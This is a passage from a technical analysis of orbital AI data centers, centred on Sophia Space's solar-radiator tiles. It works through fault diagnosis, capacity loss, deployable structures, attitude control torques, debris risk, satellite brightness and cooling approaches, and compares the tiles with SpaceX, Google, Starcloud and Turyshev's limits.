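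*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends several layers of protection. Memory should carry extra bits to correct errors, and software should regularly search it for flipped bits. Long jobs should save their progress, and important calculations should run more than once. Software should also adapt to the orbit, for example by checking more often where radiation is high. SOOS could do this over the South Atlantic Anomaly, though the company hasn't said publicly whether it will.

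### Finding faults from the ground

Operators would have to diagnose a tile from its telemetry, the measurements a satellite sends to the ground. Separate power helps with some faults and makes others worse.

| Fault | What operators would see | Effect of separate power |
|---|---|---|
| Worn battery | Voltage drops sooner in each shadow | Hurts, because neighbors can't supply power |
| Heat leaking through the thermal break | Radiator warmer and solar cells cooler than before at the same workload | Little effect |
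| Cracked solder | Faults that come and go with temperature | Helps keep the fault in one tile |
| Accumulated radiation dose | Idle current and memory errors creep up over months | Little effect, since all tiles age together |
| Latch-up | Current jumps suddenly | Helps, because one tile can restart alone |
| Silent error | Nothing unusual | No effect |
| Small debris impact | Solar current or a data link disappears at once | Helps, because a short circuit can't spread |
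| Broken solar circuit or power converter | Working chips lose power | Hurts, because the chips are stranded |

Silent errors are the hardest to find. Memon and colleagues' chip at one point gave wrong answers to 39 inputs in a row while running at normal speed, so its telemetry could have looked healthy. Operators can catch a lasting fault like that by occasionally sending each chip a problem with a known answer. A single flipped bit may affect only one result, so to find it they have to run the same job on two tiles and compare the answers, which halves the useful output.

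Suppose, as a rough example, that 5 percent of an array's chips and 5 percent of its power supply fail. If the tiles shared power, the remaining electricity would be about enough for the remaining chips, and the array would lose 5 percent of its capacity. With separately powered tiles, the failures would mostly hit different tiles, stranding working chips without power, and the array would lose nearly 10 percent. The extra loss may be worth accepting to stop electrical faults from spreading, but Alkalai mentions only the benefit.

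The tiles also depend on shared equipment. In the patent application, data from every tile passes through switches and routers at the center of the module, next to the satellite bus. If the bus can't keep the array facing the Sun, every tile loses power. The application doesn't describe backups for this equipment, although spacecraft designers normally include them.

### Losing capacity and replacing it

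Since SOOS is supposed to route around failures, an array should lose capacity a little at a time. Forethought estimates that an orbital data center would lose about 9 percent of its working chips each year, based on failures in a large Meta cluster of H100s on the ground. That comes to 38 percent over five years. Over the six years Sophia Space plans between replacements, it would be:

1 − 0.91⁶ ≈ 43 percent

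The array would average about three-quarters of its original capacity over that period. Jetsons use far less power than H100s and might last longer. At a loss of 3 percent a year, the array would be down only 17 percent after six years. Forethought considers the rate in orbit uncertain in both directions, because orbit has no dust or humidity but more radiation.

Debris is probably a smaller cause of loss. Forethought counts no confirmed failures from debris in about 27,000 satellite-years of Starlink flight, although a 60-meter module is a much larger target than any of those satellites.

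Replacement every six years over the planned 30-year life means five generations of hardware. The replacements are meant to make up for radiation and debris damage, according to Aerospace America. The interval is in line with the five to six years that NSDPI gives for chips in orbit.

The patent application describes replacing whole modules, not single tiles. The old module signals to the others that it is leaving, the network removes that module's addresses, and the module's thrusters take it out of the formation. A new module then moves into the gap. No part of the satellite would have to last 30 years, but each replacement would also discard solar cells, radiators and thrusters that still worked.

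## Building up to a megawatt

Sophia Space plans to sell tiles in three quantities, according to Aerospace America: one or a few on a customer's own satellite, a cluster of about 40 that flies nearby, and a full-scale data center of about 2,500. Neighboring tiles don't make each other hotter, so the temperatures for a single tile apply to a sheet of any size. But a large sheet still has to fit in a rocket, unfold, face the Sun and avoid other objects in orbit.

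### The module and the formation

*Space-Based Data Centers* describes 100 server modules flying in a line in the same orbit, about 1 kilometer apart. Each is 60 meters square and uses about 1 megawatt. To grow from 100 to 150 megawatts, the operator would add 50 modules to the line.

A satellite bus 2.5 meters across sits at the center of each module. The bus's own solar cells surround it, filling out a square 8 meters on a side, and the main data switches extend the square to 10 meters. Tiles cover the remaining 3,500 square meters.

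These dimensions are fairly consistent. At 259 watts per tile, 1 megawatt takes about 3,860 tiles. Dividing the area among them gives each a square 95 centimeters on a side, close to the one-meter TILE. The bus's solar cells cover about 58 square meters and would produce 16 kilowatts, just enough to run the module's four thrusters at 4 kilowatts each, with nothing left for the rest of the bus.

### How much of the megawatt reaches a chip

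The company's full-scale design packs its megawatt into a smaller area. Its 2,500 TILEs would make a square 50 meters on a side.

| | Patent application | Sophia Space |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the square | 60 m | 50 m |
| Electricity per square meter | 278 W | 400 W |
| Solar cell efficiency needed | 20 percent | 29 percent |
| Power that reaches the processors | about 580 kW | 600 to 920 kW |

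These efficiencies assume that solar cells cover the whole square. If seams, wiring and the bus took up a tenth of it, the cells would need to be 23 percent efficient for the patent's module and 33 percent for the company's square, at around 100 °C. The gallium arsenide cells on the International Space Station are 27 percent efficient when hot, which is enough for the patent's module but would give the company's square at most about 920 kilowatts. To reach a megawatt, Sophia Space needs slightly better cells or a larger sheet.

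Cells of this grade typically cost 100 times as much as rooftop cells, according to Caltech's *Space Solar Power Project Ends First In-Space Mission with Successes and Lessons* (2024). Caltech's researchers tested cheaper gallium arsenide cells in orbit for more than 240 days, and they performed consistently well.

The processors get much less than a megawatt. In the application's example, six 25-watt chips use 150 of a tile's 259 watts, or 58 percent. Conversion losses and the support quad account for nearly all the rest. DeMillo's 92 percent would leave 920 kilowatts for computing, but four Jetson AGX Orins per TILE can use only 240 of its 400 watts, or 600 kilowatts across the array. At either ratio, the processors in a "100-megawatt" data center built from these parts would use about 60 megawatts.

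### Folding and unfolding

The inventors assume a rocket like SpaceX's Starship that can lift about 100 metric tons to 500 kilometers. If modules weigh 10 kilograms per square meter, the same assumption as for a tile, each weighs 36 tons and the rocket could carry two. The full formation would then take 50 launches.

In the application, the flexible circuit boards roll up. A TILE is a slab one centimeter thick with rigid processors inside, so the company's version would more likely fold at the seams between tiles.

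The best evidence on unfolding comes from Pellegrino's group at Caltech, which designed its structures for space solar power. The group builds square frames from thin composite strips that coil up for launch and spring back into shape afterward. Reddy and Pellegrino (2023), in *Dynamics of the Caltech SSPP deployable structures*, say these squares could grow to tens of meters, but their experiments and simulations covered one quadrant of a square.

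In January 2023, Caltech launched DOLCE, a small frame 1.8 meters on a side. *Development of the Deployable on-Orbit ultraLight Composite Experiment (DOLCE)* (Gdoutos, Sommer and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier tests of how an engineering model unfolded, withstood launch loads and aged.

Unfolding should have taken three or four days, with diagonal booms drawing out the corners. But a wire between a boom and a corner snagged, stopping the process and damaging the connection between the boom and the frame. Using DOLCE's cameras and a full-size copy in the lab, the engineers worked out that the damaged frame would open more easily when sunlight warmed it. After the frame had uncoiled, part of it jammed under the mechanism. The engineers reproduced the jam on the ground, then used DOLCE's motors to vibrate the whole structure until the jammed part came free. A photograph from 29 September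 shows the frame fully open over the Arctic.

Caltech reports that the second jam had never occurred in laboratory tests. Aerospace America describes a jam that ground testing had addressed but that was worse in space. Both accounts suggest that ground tests don't fully predict how such light structures behave in space, partly because the structures sag under their own weight on Earth.

Pellegrino concluded that the flight demonstrated "the robustness of the basic concept." That seems fair, since the frame opened despite two faults. But engineers had to rescue it, and a server module has about 1,100 times the frame's area. The next table compares the module with other large, thin structures.

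| Structure | Area | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DOLCE | 3.2 m² | Unfolded in orbit, 2023 |
| NASA's ACS3 solar sail | 80 m² | Unfolded in orbit, 2024 |
| Larger NASA solar sail | 1,650 m² | One quadrant unfolded on the ground, 2024 |
| All the Space Station's solar panels | 2,250 m² | In orbit, on separate wings |
| Server module | 3,600 m² | Design only |

The larger sail is also a film 2.5 microns thick, while a TILE is 4,000 times as thick and full of electronics. The company's 40-tile cluster is a sensible intermediate step because it would cover only about 40 square meters, well within what engineers have unfolded in orbit.

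The inventors would also accept other folding methods, such as MegaROSA, a larger version of the Roll Out Solar Array (ROSA). Deployable Space Systems' *ROSA flight demonstration hardware successfully deploys on ISS* (2017) reports that ROSA unrolled on composite booms at the Space Station. Redwire, which now owns Deployable Space Systems, became a partner of Sophia Space (2026) in September.

Robots might avoid the unfolding problem by joining separate tiles in orbit. In November, Caltech (2026) announced that a robotic demonstration had built a structure in space. This approach would suit rigid tiles well, but assembling thousands of them, each with a fiber connection, is a much bigger job than the demonstration.

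### Keeping the sheet flat

A computing sheet doesn't have to be very flat. A tile tilted 10 degrees away from the Sun loses only 1.5 percent of its sunlight, so the edges of a module could curl back by more than 2 meters with little effect. A solar power satellite tolerates less bending, because its transmitters have to work together as one antenna.

Slow vibration is harder to deal with. For the same construction, the time a flat structure takes to sway once grows with the square of its width. If a frame like DOLCE swayed once a second, a 60-meter version would take about 18 minutes per sway. Deeper beams would stiffen it but add weight. The thrusters push near the center, while the corners are 42 meters away, so a burst of thrust could start the sheet swaying. A control system that treated the sway as a turn of the whole module could make the swaying worse.

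Pellegrino's group has worked on these problems for years. Caltech Library lists his papers on how fast a flexible spacecraft can safely turn, on the stability of frames that hold stretched membranes, and on measuring a sheet's shape with sun sensors spread across it. Tiles could also provide a rough measurement of the sheet's shape, since each one's solar output depends on its angle to the Sun.

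### The thruster sum

To show that a module can control its direction, the inventors work through a short calculation. A thruster that pushes with 0.10 newtons, 1 meter from the center of gravity, produces a turning force, or torque, of 0.10 newton-meters. They take the required torque to be 0.00124 newton-meters:

0.10 ÷ 0.00124 ≈ 80

The thruster therefore has to run one-eightieth of the time, which is about 110 hours a year or 18 minutes a day.

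The arithmetic is right, but the inventors don't explain where the 0.00124 comes from. They first call it the torque the thrusters can provide and then the torque the module needs. It might be the torque from sunlight, which pushes on a 3,600-square-meter sheet with about 0.016 newtons. If that push were centered 8 centimeters from the module's balance point, it would produce about this much torque.

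A much larger torque comes from gravity. The Earth pulls slightly harder on the nearer parts of a large sheet than on the farther parts. The pulls balance when the sheet lies exactly in the plane of its orbit. But a sheet that squarely faces the Sun tilts out of that plane by up to 32 degrees near one solstice, and gravity then twists it back. Averaged over an orbit, the torque is:

torque = ¾ × n² × (m × L² ÷ 12) × sin 2θ

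Here n is 2π divided by the orbital period in seconds, m is the module's mass, L is its width and θ is the tilt. For a 36-ton module at 800 kilometers:

¾ × 0.00104² × (36,000 × 60² ÷ 12) × sin 64° ≈ 8 newton-meters

That torque is about 80 times what the thruster in the example can produce, even if it fires continuously. A module a tenth as heavy would still need eight times the thruster's torque. Moving the thrusters to the edges of the sheet would give them 30 times the leverage, but several would still have to run continuously through that part of the year.

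The simple remedy is to leave the sheet in the plane of its orbit, where gravity helps to hold it, instead of following the Sun exactly. The module would lose about 15 percent of its sunlight at the worst time of year and about 5 percent over the whole year, and the radiator would no longer lean toward the Earth. The omission doesn't defeat the design, but the figure of 18 minutes a day holds only for a module that runs below the full megawatt for much of the year.

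Drag is a smaller omission at 800 kilometers, because the air is thin and a module in the plane of its orbit flies through it edge-on. Even with a 32-degree tilt, drag would peak at around 0.001 newtons, or perhaps ten times that when solar activity expands the upper atmosphere.

### Raising the orbit and joining the line

Drag matters more if the rocket releases the module at 500 kilometers, where the air is roughly 50 times as dense. Drag on a tilted sheet could then cancel more than half of one thruster's thrust, so the module should climb edge-on.

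Climbing to 800 kilometers requires a speed change of about 160 meters per second. With all four thrusters pushing the same way at 0.10 newtons each, a 36-ton module would need about five and a half months. The thrusters have their own solar cells, so the tiles could start computing on the way up. The thrusters are at the center of the sheet, and the orbit lies almost in the sheet's plane. The inventors don't explain how the thrusters would push the module along its orbit without their exhaust hitting the tiles.

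A single line is a fairly easy formation to keep, because modules following each other along one orbit are subject to nearly the same forces. For Google's Project Suncatcher, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect the main disturbances to be the Earth's bulge and possibly differences in drag between satellites. Modules in a line still have to match heights closely, because a module 1 meter higher than its neighbor falls behind by about 134 meters a day and could drift into the next module within about a week.

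When the operator replaces a module, the others can also shift along the line, so the new one doesn't have to take the old one's exact place. Lowering the old module would also take months.

### Data links

Inside a module, a switch in each support quad passes data from nearby processors to the switches and routers at the center. The inventors give no data rates for these links.

The connections between modules are likely to be the bottleneck. If each module had a laser link carrying 100 gigabits per second, shared among 10,000 Jetsons, each Jetson would get 1.25 megabytes per second, thousands of times less than the T4000's built-in links provide. A job would have to stay mostly within one module, and the formation would work more like 100 separate data centers than one large one. A failed module could also cut the line in two unless the lasers could reach past it.

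Project Suncatcher would put its satellites closer together. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) describes Suncatcher's example of 81 satellites within a radius of about 1 kilometer, with neighbors 100 to 300 meters apart. Sixty-meter sheets couldn't safely fly that close. The paper also considers spacing satellites evenly around an orbit. One hundred modules would then be 450 kilometers apart, which would make the links harder to build but keep some modules in sunlight during the shadow season.

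A line 101 kilometers long passes over any one ground station for about 15 minutes at most, so the inventors would relay data through other satellites orbiting at around 500 kilometers. People in places where it is near sunrise or sunset are close to the plane of the orbit, but those near noon or midnight are about a quarter of the way around the globe from it. Light takes almost 40 milliseconds to cover that distance, which is acceptable for most uses of a language model.

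### Collisions and debris

More than a million pieces of debris between 1 and 10 centimeters across orbit close to the Earth (Marcy, 2026, *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*). Most are too small to track, so a module can't dodge them.

A rough estimate of how often they would hit a module starts by spreading a million pieces evenly through the 1.1 trillion cubic kilometers between 500 and 2,000 kilometers up. Suppose they cross the sheet at 4.7 kilometers per second on average, measured face-on. In a year, a 3,600-square-meter module would sweep through about 530,000 cubic kilometers:

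530,000 × (1,000,000 ÷ 1.1 trillion) ≈ 0.5 hits a year

Over six years, 100 modules would take about 300 hits. A strength of the tile design is that most hits would destroy only a tile or two out of thousands, and SOOS is meant to route work around the dead tiles. The Space Station has survived more than 1,400 recorded impacts, Marcy notes, though those mostly left pits and craters.

A hit on the bus would be far more serious. The bus takes up less than 0.2 percent of the module's area, but unless the builders armor it, 300 hits would carry roughly a 40 percent chance that at least one module loses its bus. That module would become a 36-ton sheet adrift a kilometer from its neighbors, and at an altitude of 800 kilometers it would probably stay in orbit for decades. Regulators count the risk of hitting large objects as zero while a satellite can maneuver, according to *Critical Sizes of Satellite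 Constellations* (2026), so their assessments largely miss this case.

The inventors chose an altitude of 800 kilometers partly because they expected little traffic there, but that may change. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports that the Federal Communications Commission approved SpaceX's plan for a million data center satellites on 25 November 2026. In an earlier filing, SpaceX put its dawn-dusk satellites at 707 to 744 and 967 to 1,002 kilometers, below and above the patent's orbit. Blue Origin has applied for 51,600 satellites between 500 and 1,800 kilometers.

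SpaceX calculates in its reply to critics, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), that its system would occupy only 0.005 percent of the available volume. The company also says it shares its satellites' predicted positions about once an hour and had only one inactive satellite in orbit after more than 20,000 satellite-years. The safety record is better evidence than the volume figure, since satellites and debris keep crossing each other's paths. But most of that experience comes from lower orbits, where drag removes a dead satellite within a few years.

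### Brightness

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, with lower numbers for brighter objects. The International Astronomical Union recommends that satellites be fainter than magnitude 7, which is just too faint to see with the naked eye. The limit is stricter above 550 kilometers, and is about 7.4 at 800 kilometers.

*Rings in the Sky* (Boley, Lawler and Rein, 2026) estimates brightness by treating a satellite as a diffusely reflecting sphere. The formula gives a magnitude of −1.3 for a 3,600-square-meter module directly overhead at sunset. That is nearly as bright as Sirius, the brightest star in the night sky, and about 3,000 times the recommended brightness limit.

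A flat module would probably look much fainter than this for most of the year. After sunset, an observer on the night side looks back toward the line between day and night, and so mostly sees the shaded side of the sheet, where the radiator is. By contrast, *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory* (Jangid, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) models satellites with separate white radiator panels that can catch sunlight, and solar arrays that can flash at magnitude 2 to 4.

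The advantage has limits. Near the winter solstice, part of the orbit passes over the night side, and some observers would see the sunlit face. A module that lost control would tumble and flash. Boley and colleagues cite a failure rate of about 1 percent for Starlink satellites in orbit, which would mean one such module in a formation of 100. The radiator would also direct its full infrared emission toward the night side, which would be a problem for infrared telescopes even when the module is dark to the eye.

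One hundred modules would disrupt astronomy far less than the constellations that Jangid and colleagues studied. They found that a million satellites would leave streaks in about 20 percent of the Rubin Observatory's exposures over a year, and in up to 80 percent on some nights. The worst losses come near twilight, when, according to Scientific American, some astronomers search for near-Earth asteroids.

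SpaceX says magnitude 7 is its goal for the new satellites and that it is working with observatories on ways to avoid them. Boley and colleagues acknowledge that operators have tried to dim their earlier satellites but point out that these are still much brighter than recommended. The European Southern Observatory (ESO) said in December that the approved project would "fundamentally alter the night sky." The FCC ruled that effects on astronomy are outside its jurisdiction, which leaves dimming largely to the operators. Sophia Space doesn't appear to have published a brightness target for its modules.

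## Comparing it with other ways to cool computers in orbit

Every satellite gets rid of its heat through a radiator, so designs for orbital data centers differ mainly in how heat gets from the chips to the radiator. In a tile, heat moves through solid material for a few tens of centimeters at most. Most of Sophia Space's rivals plan to use a fluid, which lets them pack chips close together and put the radiator elsewhere.

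### Pumped loops and the Space Station

In a pumped loop, liquid flows through a cold plate, a metal block pressed against the chips. The liquid picks up their heat, carries it through tubes in the radiator and returns cooler to the pump. A loop can remove thousands of watts from a few square centimeters, which a thin sheet of graphite can't do.

The best-known example cools the International Space Station. Water loops collect heat inside the cabin and pass it to ammonia loops outside, whose radiators reject 70 kilowatts. The six radiator wings each measure about 23 by 3.4 meters, which makes about 470 square meters of panel:

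470 m² ÷ 70 kW ≈ 6.7 m² per kilowatt

A tile needs only 3.9 square meters per kilowatt, even though it radiates from one face and the station's wings radiate from both. The station needs more area because its ammonia has to return at about 3 °C to keep the cabin cool and dry for the crew, and a radiator that cold emits little heat. Computers can use much warmer coolant, so a data center with the same technology could need far less area per kilowatt than the station.

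The International Space Station's cooling system is a more useful guide to reliability. In 2010 an ammonia pump failed and shut down one of the two external cooling loops, and astronauts needed three spacewalks to replace it. An orbital data center would have no astronauts, so it would need spare pumps already in place and valves to switch between them.

### Starcloud's H100

Starcloud has already flown a much larger chip than any TILE would carry. Its first satellite took an NVIDIA H100 into space in November 2025 (*AsterMind V1*, 2026). The server version of that GPU can draw 700 watts, more than ten times as much as each Jetson in a TILE. The satellite ran a Google language model, according to Particle News' *Nvidia debuts space ready AI module as Starcloud seeks FCC OK*.

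This is good evidence that a data-center GPU can survive a launch and work in orbit, but weaker evidence about cooling. The satellite weighed about 60 kilograms, and if all of it warmed evenly, 700 watts would raise its temperature by less than 1 °C a minute. It could run the chip at full power for a quarter of an hour and cool down afterward, whereas a commercial data center would have to shed heat as fast as it produced it.

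Lux Research's *Are Orbital Data Centers the Future of AI Infrastructure?* reports that Starcloud is exploring liquid cooling and unfolding radiators for larger satellites. The company's figure of 633 watts per square meter is equivalent to about 1.6 square meters per kilowatt. Starcloud-2, planned for 2027, is meant to test several processors together with the company's own thermal and power systems. Its results should provide more information about cooling than the first flight did.

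### Starmind and Kyber Galaxy

Knobbe Martens' *Sophia Space and Caltech obtain orbital data center patent* quotes Alkalai as saying, "You can't simply take a terrestrial data center and move it into space." SpaceX and NVIDIA are trying something fairly close to that. Their Kyber Galaxy, announced on 1 December 2026, puts the 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 processors of a ground rack into one enclosure. NVIDIA wants it to have a third of the rack's weight and volume, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026).

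Making the computer smaller doesn't reduce the heat it produces. The GPUs alone, at about 2,300 watts each, would produce about 166 kilowatts, and *Heterogeneous Space Data Centers* (2026) gives a figure of roughly 180 to 220 kilowatts for the whole rack. NVIDIA leaves the cooling, spacecraft and solar arrays to its partners.

SpaceX plans to cool AI1, its first Starmind satellite, with a liquid radiator that unfolds in orbit. Notebookcheck reports that prototypes should fly in early 2027, with volume production later that year. *Heterogeneous Space Data Centers* lists the Vera Rubin version for the last quarter of 2027.

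The same paper estimates that a large computing satellite of this class needs at least 225 to 350 square meters of radiator at 77 °C, plus another 25 to 67 percent to allow for heat from the Sun and the Earth. It also needs 540 to 850 square meters of solar array. To produce the same electricity at 259 watts each, Sophia Space's tiles would cover about 680 to 1,070 square meters, and they already have the radiator on the back. The two approaches therefore need a similar total area, but SpaceX has to unfold both radiators and solar arrays, while Sophia Space has to unfold only its tiles.

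SpaceX puts 72 GPUs close enough together to work as a single machine. A tile satellite with the same power would spread its computing over hundreds of square meters, and its chips would have far slower links.

### Heat pipes and small pumps

Google's Project Suncatcher shares more of Sophia Space's reasoning. Its design relies mainly on heat pipes and separate radiator surfaces because pumps have moving parts that can fail, according to The Decoder's *AI in space requires new cooling tech and cheap rockets*.

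The design in Google's US patent 12,790,035 is even closer to a tile. According to Nebula's summary, the patent describes a satellite module with an AI chip right next to a solar panel and heat pipes that carry the chip's heat away. Putting the chip there shortens the wiring, as in a tile. The pipes also let Google use a larger chip.

Google also has hardware in orbit. *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a prototype built with Planet and carrying four of Google's TPUs launched on a Falcon 9 on 1 October 2026. The mission will test how the chips handle launch, radiation and extreme temperatures. If Google publishes chip and radiator temperatures from continuous runs, they would be the best public evidence yet on cooling AI chips without a pump, although they would not test Sophia Space's thermal break or heat spreader.

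The design most similar to the tile is the University of Austin's, which also puts chips between solar cells and a radiator. Gaalema and colleagues make the radiator panel out of vapor chambers, which are flat heat pipes, and use it as the only structure supporting the solar cells. They propose a 16-megawatt satellite, far larger than Sophia Space's module, and acknowledge that vapor-chamber efficiency limits the size of the panels.

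The University of Pennsylvania team's design uses small pumps. It strings many computing units along a tether, which is pulled tight by the difference in gravity between its ends. Each unit has its own pump, so a pump failure would stop only that unit. Alkalai's objection that cooling becomes "almost impossible" beyond a certain size is about central cooling systems, which this design doesn't have.

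### The designs side by side

The table gives areas and masses per kilowatt of heat. The station's and Starcloud's panels radiate from both faces, while the other areas are for one face only.

| Design | Pump | Radiator temperature | Radiator area per kW | Mass per kW | Chip power | Flight status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Station | Yes | Coolant returns at about 3 °C | 6.7 m² | 100 kg, wings only | – | In use |
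| Starcloud | Planned for larger satellites | About 20 °C | 1.6 m² | – | Up to 700 W | Flew one H100, 2025 |
| Starmind AI1 | Yes | 77 °C, outside estimate | 1.6–2.1 m² | – | About 2,300 W | Prototypes due early 2027 |
| Project Suncatcher | None, heat pipes | – | – | – | – | Prototype launched October 2026 |
| University of Pennsylvania | Yes, one small loop per unit | – | – | – | About 2 kW per unit | Design only |
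| University of Austin | None, vapor chambers | About 35 °C | – | – | – | Design only |
| Turyshev's 1 MW example | Yes | 77 °C | 2.0 m² | 10 kg, radiator only | – | Calculation only |
| Tile | None | 9 °C, calculated | 3.9 m² | 39 kg, whole tile, assumed weight | Up to 60 W | Not flown |

The tile's 39 kilograms includes its solar cells, structure and computers, so it isn't comparable with the masses for radiators alone.

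### Hot radiators and cool ones

A tile needs more radiator area partly because it runs cool and its front absorbs sunlight, leaving only the back to radiate the chips' heat. A separate panel edge-on to the Sun can radiate from both faces. *AsterMind V1* cites an estimate that about 4 square meters of such panel can shed 4 kilowatts at 45 °C.

Turyshev calculates that raising a radiator's temperature from 77 to 127 °C would cut its mass by 41 percent. But the temperature drops at each step as heat moves through the chip's package, the cold plate, the liquid and the panel, so a radiator at 77 °C already pushes many processors close to their limits. The plate under a TILE's Jetson would be at about 15 °C, which gives Sophia Space a large margin for error.

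Computing power is tied to area on any solar-powered satellite because the solar cells limit the total power available, although this is usually described as a feature of tiles. A cooling loop lets a designer collect power from a large array and use it all in one small box. This helps with training and with very large models, but it is of little use for searching satellite images.

It isn't clear which approach is lighter. Turyshev's radiator weighs 12.5 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, and he allows another 3 to 12 for packaging the computers and moving their heat. If a tile has one millimeter of graphite and one of aluminum, these weigh about 4.6 kilograms per square meter:

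4.6 kg ÷ 0.259 kW ≈ 18 kg per kilowatt of electricity

This is in the same range. The tile's metal also supports its solar cells, which should save some weight elsewhere. Turyshev may also underestimate the weight of pumped designs, since he assumes 5 kilograms per square meter of radiator. *Bandwidth, Latency, and 400 Million Kilometers* (2026), a study of computers orbiting Mars, allows 5 to 10 kilograms per square meter for a radiator and its heat-transport equipment. The station's wings weigh about 7.5 kilograms per square meter of radiating surface. But Sophia Space doesn't appear to have published a weight for its TILE, and a heavier tile could easily do worse than a pumped design.

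Leaks are a clearer advantage for the tile. Turyshev gives the chance that a radiator goes a whole mission without a puncture as:

P₀ = e^(−φAT)

Here φ is the number of punctures per square meter per year, A is the exposed area and T is the mission length in years. His 1-megawatt example has 2,500 square meters of radiating surface, which could fit on 1,250 square meters of two-sided panel. At the debris rate estimated earlier for a server module, that panel would take about one hit in six years from pieces larger than a centimeter. The chance of no hit over that period would be e⁻¹, or 37 percent. Smaller particles, which are much more common, can also pierce a tube.

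A single loop would be too risky at those odds. Engineers can split the radiator into sections and close off a damaged one, but the extra valves, pipes and sensors add weight. Tiles with graphite spreaders contain no fluid, so a hit on one can't drain its neighbors.

### Does active cooling take half the power?

DeMillo's claim that active cooling takes about half of a server's power doesn't fit an ordinary pumped loop. Suppose that water carries 200 kilowatts, about the heat of one Kyber Galaxy, and warms by 10 °C as it passes the chips. The flow has to be:

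200,000 W ÷ (4,186 J per kg per °C × 10 °C) ≈ 4.8 kg per second

That is about 0.0048 cubic meters per second. Turyshev's formula for pump power multiplies the volume flow by the pressure drop and divides by the pump's efficiency. With an assumed drop of 200,000 pascals, about twice atmospheric pressure at sea level, and an efficiency of 50 percent:

0.0048 × 200,000 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 1,900 W

The pump would use about 1 percent as much power as the computers. A loop with ten times the pressure drop would still need only about 10 percent.

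For each watt of heat it moves, a heat pump needs a minimum power, in watts, equal to the temperature difference divided by the colder temperature in kelvins. Moving heat from 20 °C to a radiator at 77 °C takes at least 0.19 watts per watt of heat. A real machine might reach 45 percent of the ideal efficiency, so it would need about 0.43 watts, and cooling would take 30 percent of the total power. For cooling to take half the total power, the same machine would have to raise the heat by about 130 degrees, to a radiator at 150 °C.

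So DeMillo's figure is possible only for an unusual design. Boyle says traditional designs use heat pumps as well as circulating fluids, which may be where the comparison comes from. A data center satellite has little reason to use a heat pump if its chips can run hotter than its radiator. Turyshev's example sends heat straight from the chips to a hot radiator. He assumes that everything other than computing, including cooling, communications, pointing and some electrical losses, takes 20 percent of the satellite's regulated power.

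### The 92 percent figure

DeMillo's statement that 92 percent of the power is left for computing is harder to check because it conflicts with the patent application, which gives a conversion efficiency of 80 percent. At that efficiency, the processors can get at most 80 percent of the power.

One explanation is that DeMillo starts counting after the conversion. The processors' share of the solar cells' output would then be:

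0.80 × 0.92 ≈ 74 percent

Another possibility is that the company now has better converters. This is plausible, since Turyshev gives 88 to 95 percent as the usual efficiency between a satellite's solar cells and its main power supply. But at 92 percent overall, even a 95 percent efficient converter would leave only about 3 percent of the power for heaters, network switches and charging the battery.

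For his pumped satellite, Turyshev assumes 92 percent efficiency up to the main supply and gives the computers 80 percent of what remains, which also comes to 74 percent. The tile therefore has no power advantage if DeMillo left out the conversion losses. If DeMillo's 92 percent covers all the losses, a tile gets about a quarter more computing from the same solar cells, a useful gain but well short of the doubling his comparison implies.

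Sophia Space could settle this by publishing measurements of the power leaving the solar cells and the power entering the Jetsons in a working TILE.

### Turyshev's limits

Turyshev's preprint appeared in the spring of 2026 and got wider attention in November, when Tomaswick (2026) reported on it in *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers*. The word "wall" overstates the conclusions of Turyshev, who calls orbital data centers "technically feasible spacecraft systems" and asks when they could compete with data centers on the ground.

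His main measure is the satellite's mass for each kilowatt that reaches the computers. In his 1-megawatt example, the solar arrays account for 16.9 kilograms and the radiators for 12.5. He needs no batteries because he assumes a dawn-dusk orbit with no shadow. Structure, propulsion, shielding and the rest add somewhere between 5 and 30:

16.9 + 12.5 + (5 to 30) ≈ 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt

The second constraint is getting data to and from the ground. A laser link with a peak of 200 gigabits per second would average about 26, because the satellite is usually out of sight of a ground station and clouds sometimes block the beam. For a 1-megawatt satellite that is busy 80 percent of the time, that average allows 14.8 gigabytes of data transfer per kilowatt-hour of computing. A 10-megawatt satellite with the same link gets a tenth as much per kilowatt-hour.

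Turyshev also accounts for computing lost to failures. If satellites have a 10 percent annual risk of failure over a five-year mission, each unit of computing costs 27 percent more than it would if none failed. If newer chips also reduce the value of the old ones by 20 percent a year, the increase is 93 percent.

He thinks these limits matter more for some jobs than for others. He considers processing data that satellites collect a credible early use. He also favors adding computers to communications satellites, which already have the links. He is most doubtful about general computing for people on the ground.

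### Which limits apply to tiles

The need for a large solar array applies fully to Sophia Space's tiles. To give processors 1 megawatt, the company would need 4,200 to 4,800 square meters of tiles when new, depending on whether 92 or 80 percent of each tile's 259 watts reaches the processors. With Turyshev's 15 percent allowance for aging, the range rises to 4,900 to 5,700 square meters. His example needs 5,640 square meters.

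Sophia Space's tile design avoids the need for a separate radiator. Turyshev assumes that his radiators absorb 150 watts per square meter from their surroundings, so they have to be 30 percent larger. If a tile's radiator absorbed that much, it would warm from 9 °C to about 30 °C, which is still cool enough for a processor. Turyshev saves weight mainly by running the radiator hotter so that it can be smaller. Sophia Space can't do this, because a smaller radiator would leave some of the tile's solar cells with no radiator behind them.

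The total mass limit probably applies too. If 92 percent of the power reaches the processors, a satellite made of tiles must weigh less than about 8 kilograms per square meter, including the bus and structure, to beat Turyshev's lightest case. The patent's modules would weigh about 10 kilograms per square meter under the earlier assumption.

The data limit is the same for any satellite, but it matters less for some AI work than Turyshev's figures might suggest. At the speeds NVIDIA measured, a 70-watt Jetson T4000 would produce 2 to 11 million tokens per kilowatt-hour. At about four bytes each, that is 8 to 45 megabytes of text, far below Turyshev's 14.8 gigabytes. Prompts would add to this, but probably not enough to fill the link. Sending raw images up from the ground for processing could easily fill it, but images taken in orbit don't need to be sent up.

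Proponents mostly respond to the mass limit by saying that launches will get cheaper. Google's researchers think launch prices could fall below $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, The Decoder reports, and Forethought considers SpaceX's Starship the only vehicle on track to make large orbital data centers affordable. Turyshev's model already accounts for launch price, which is one of its inputs. Cheaper launches would also help every design in the table, so they are not an argument for tiles in particular.

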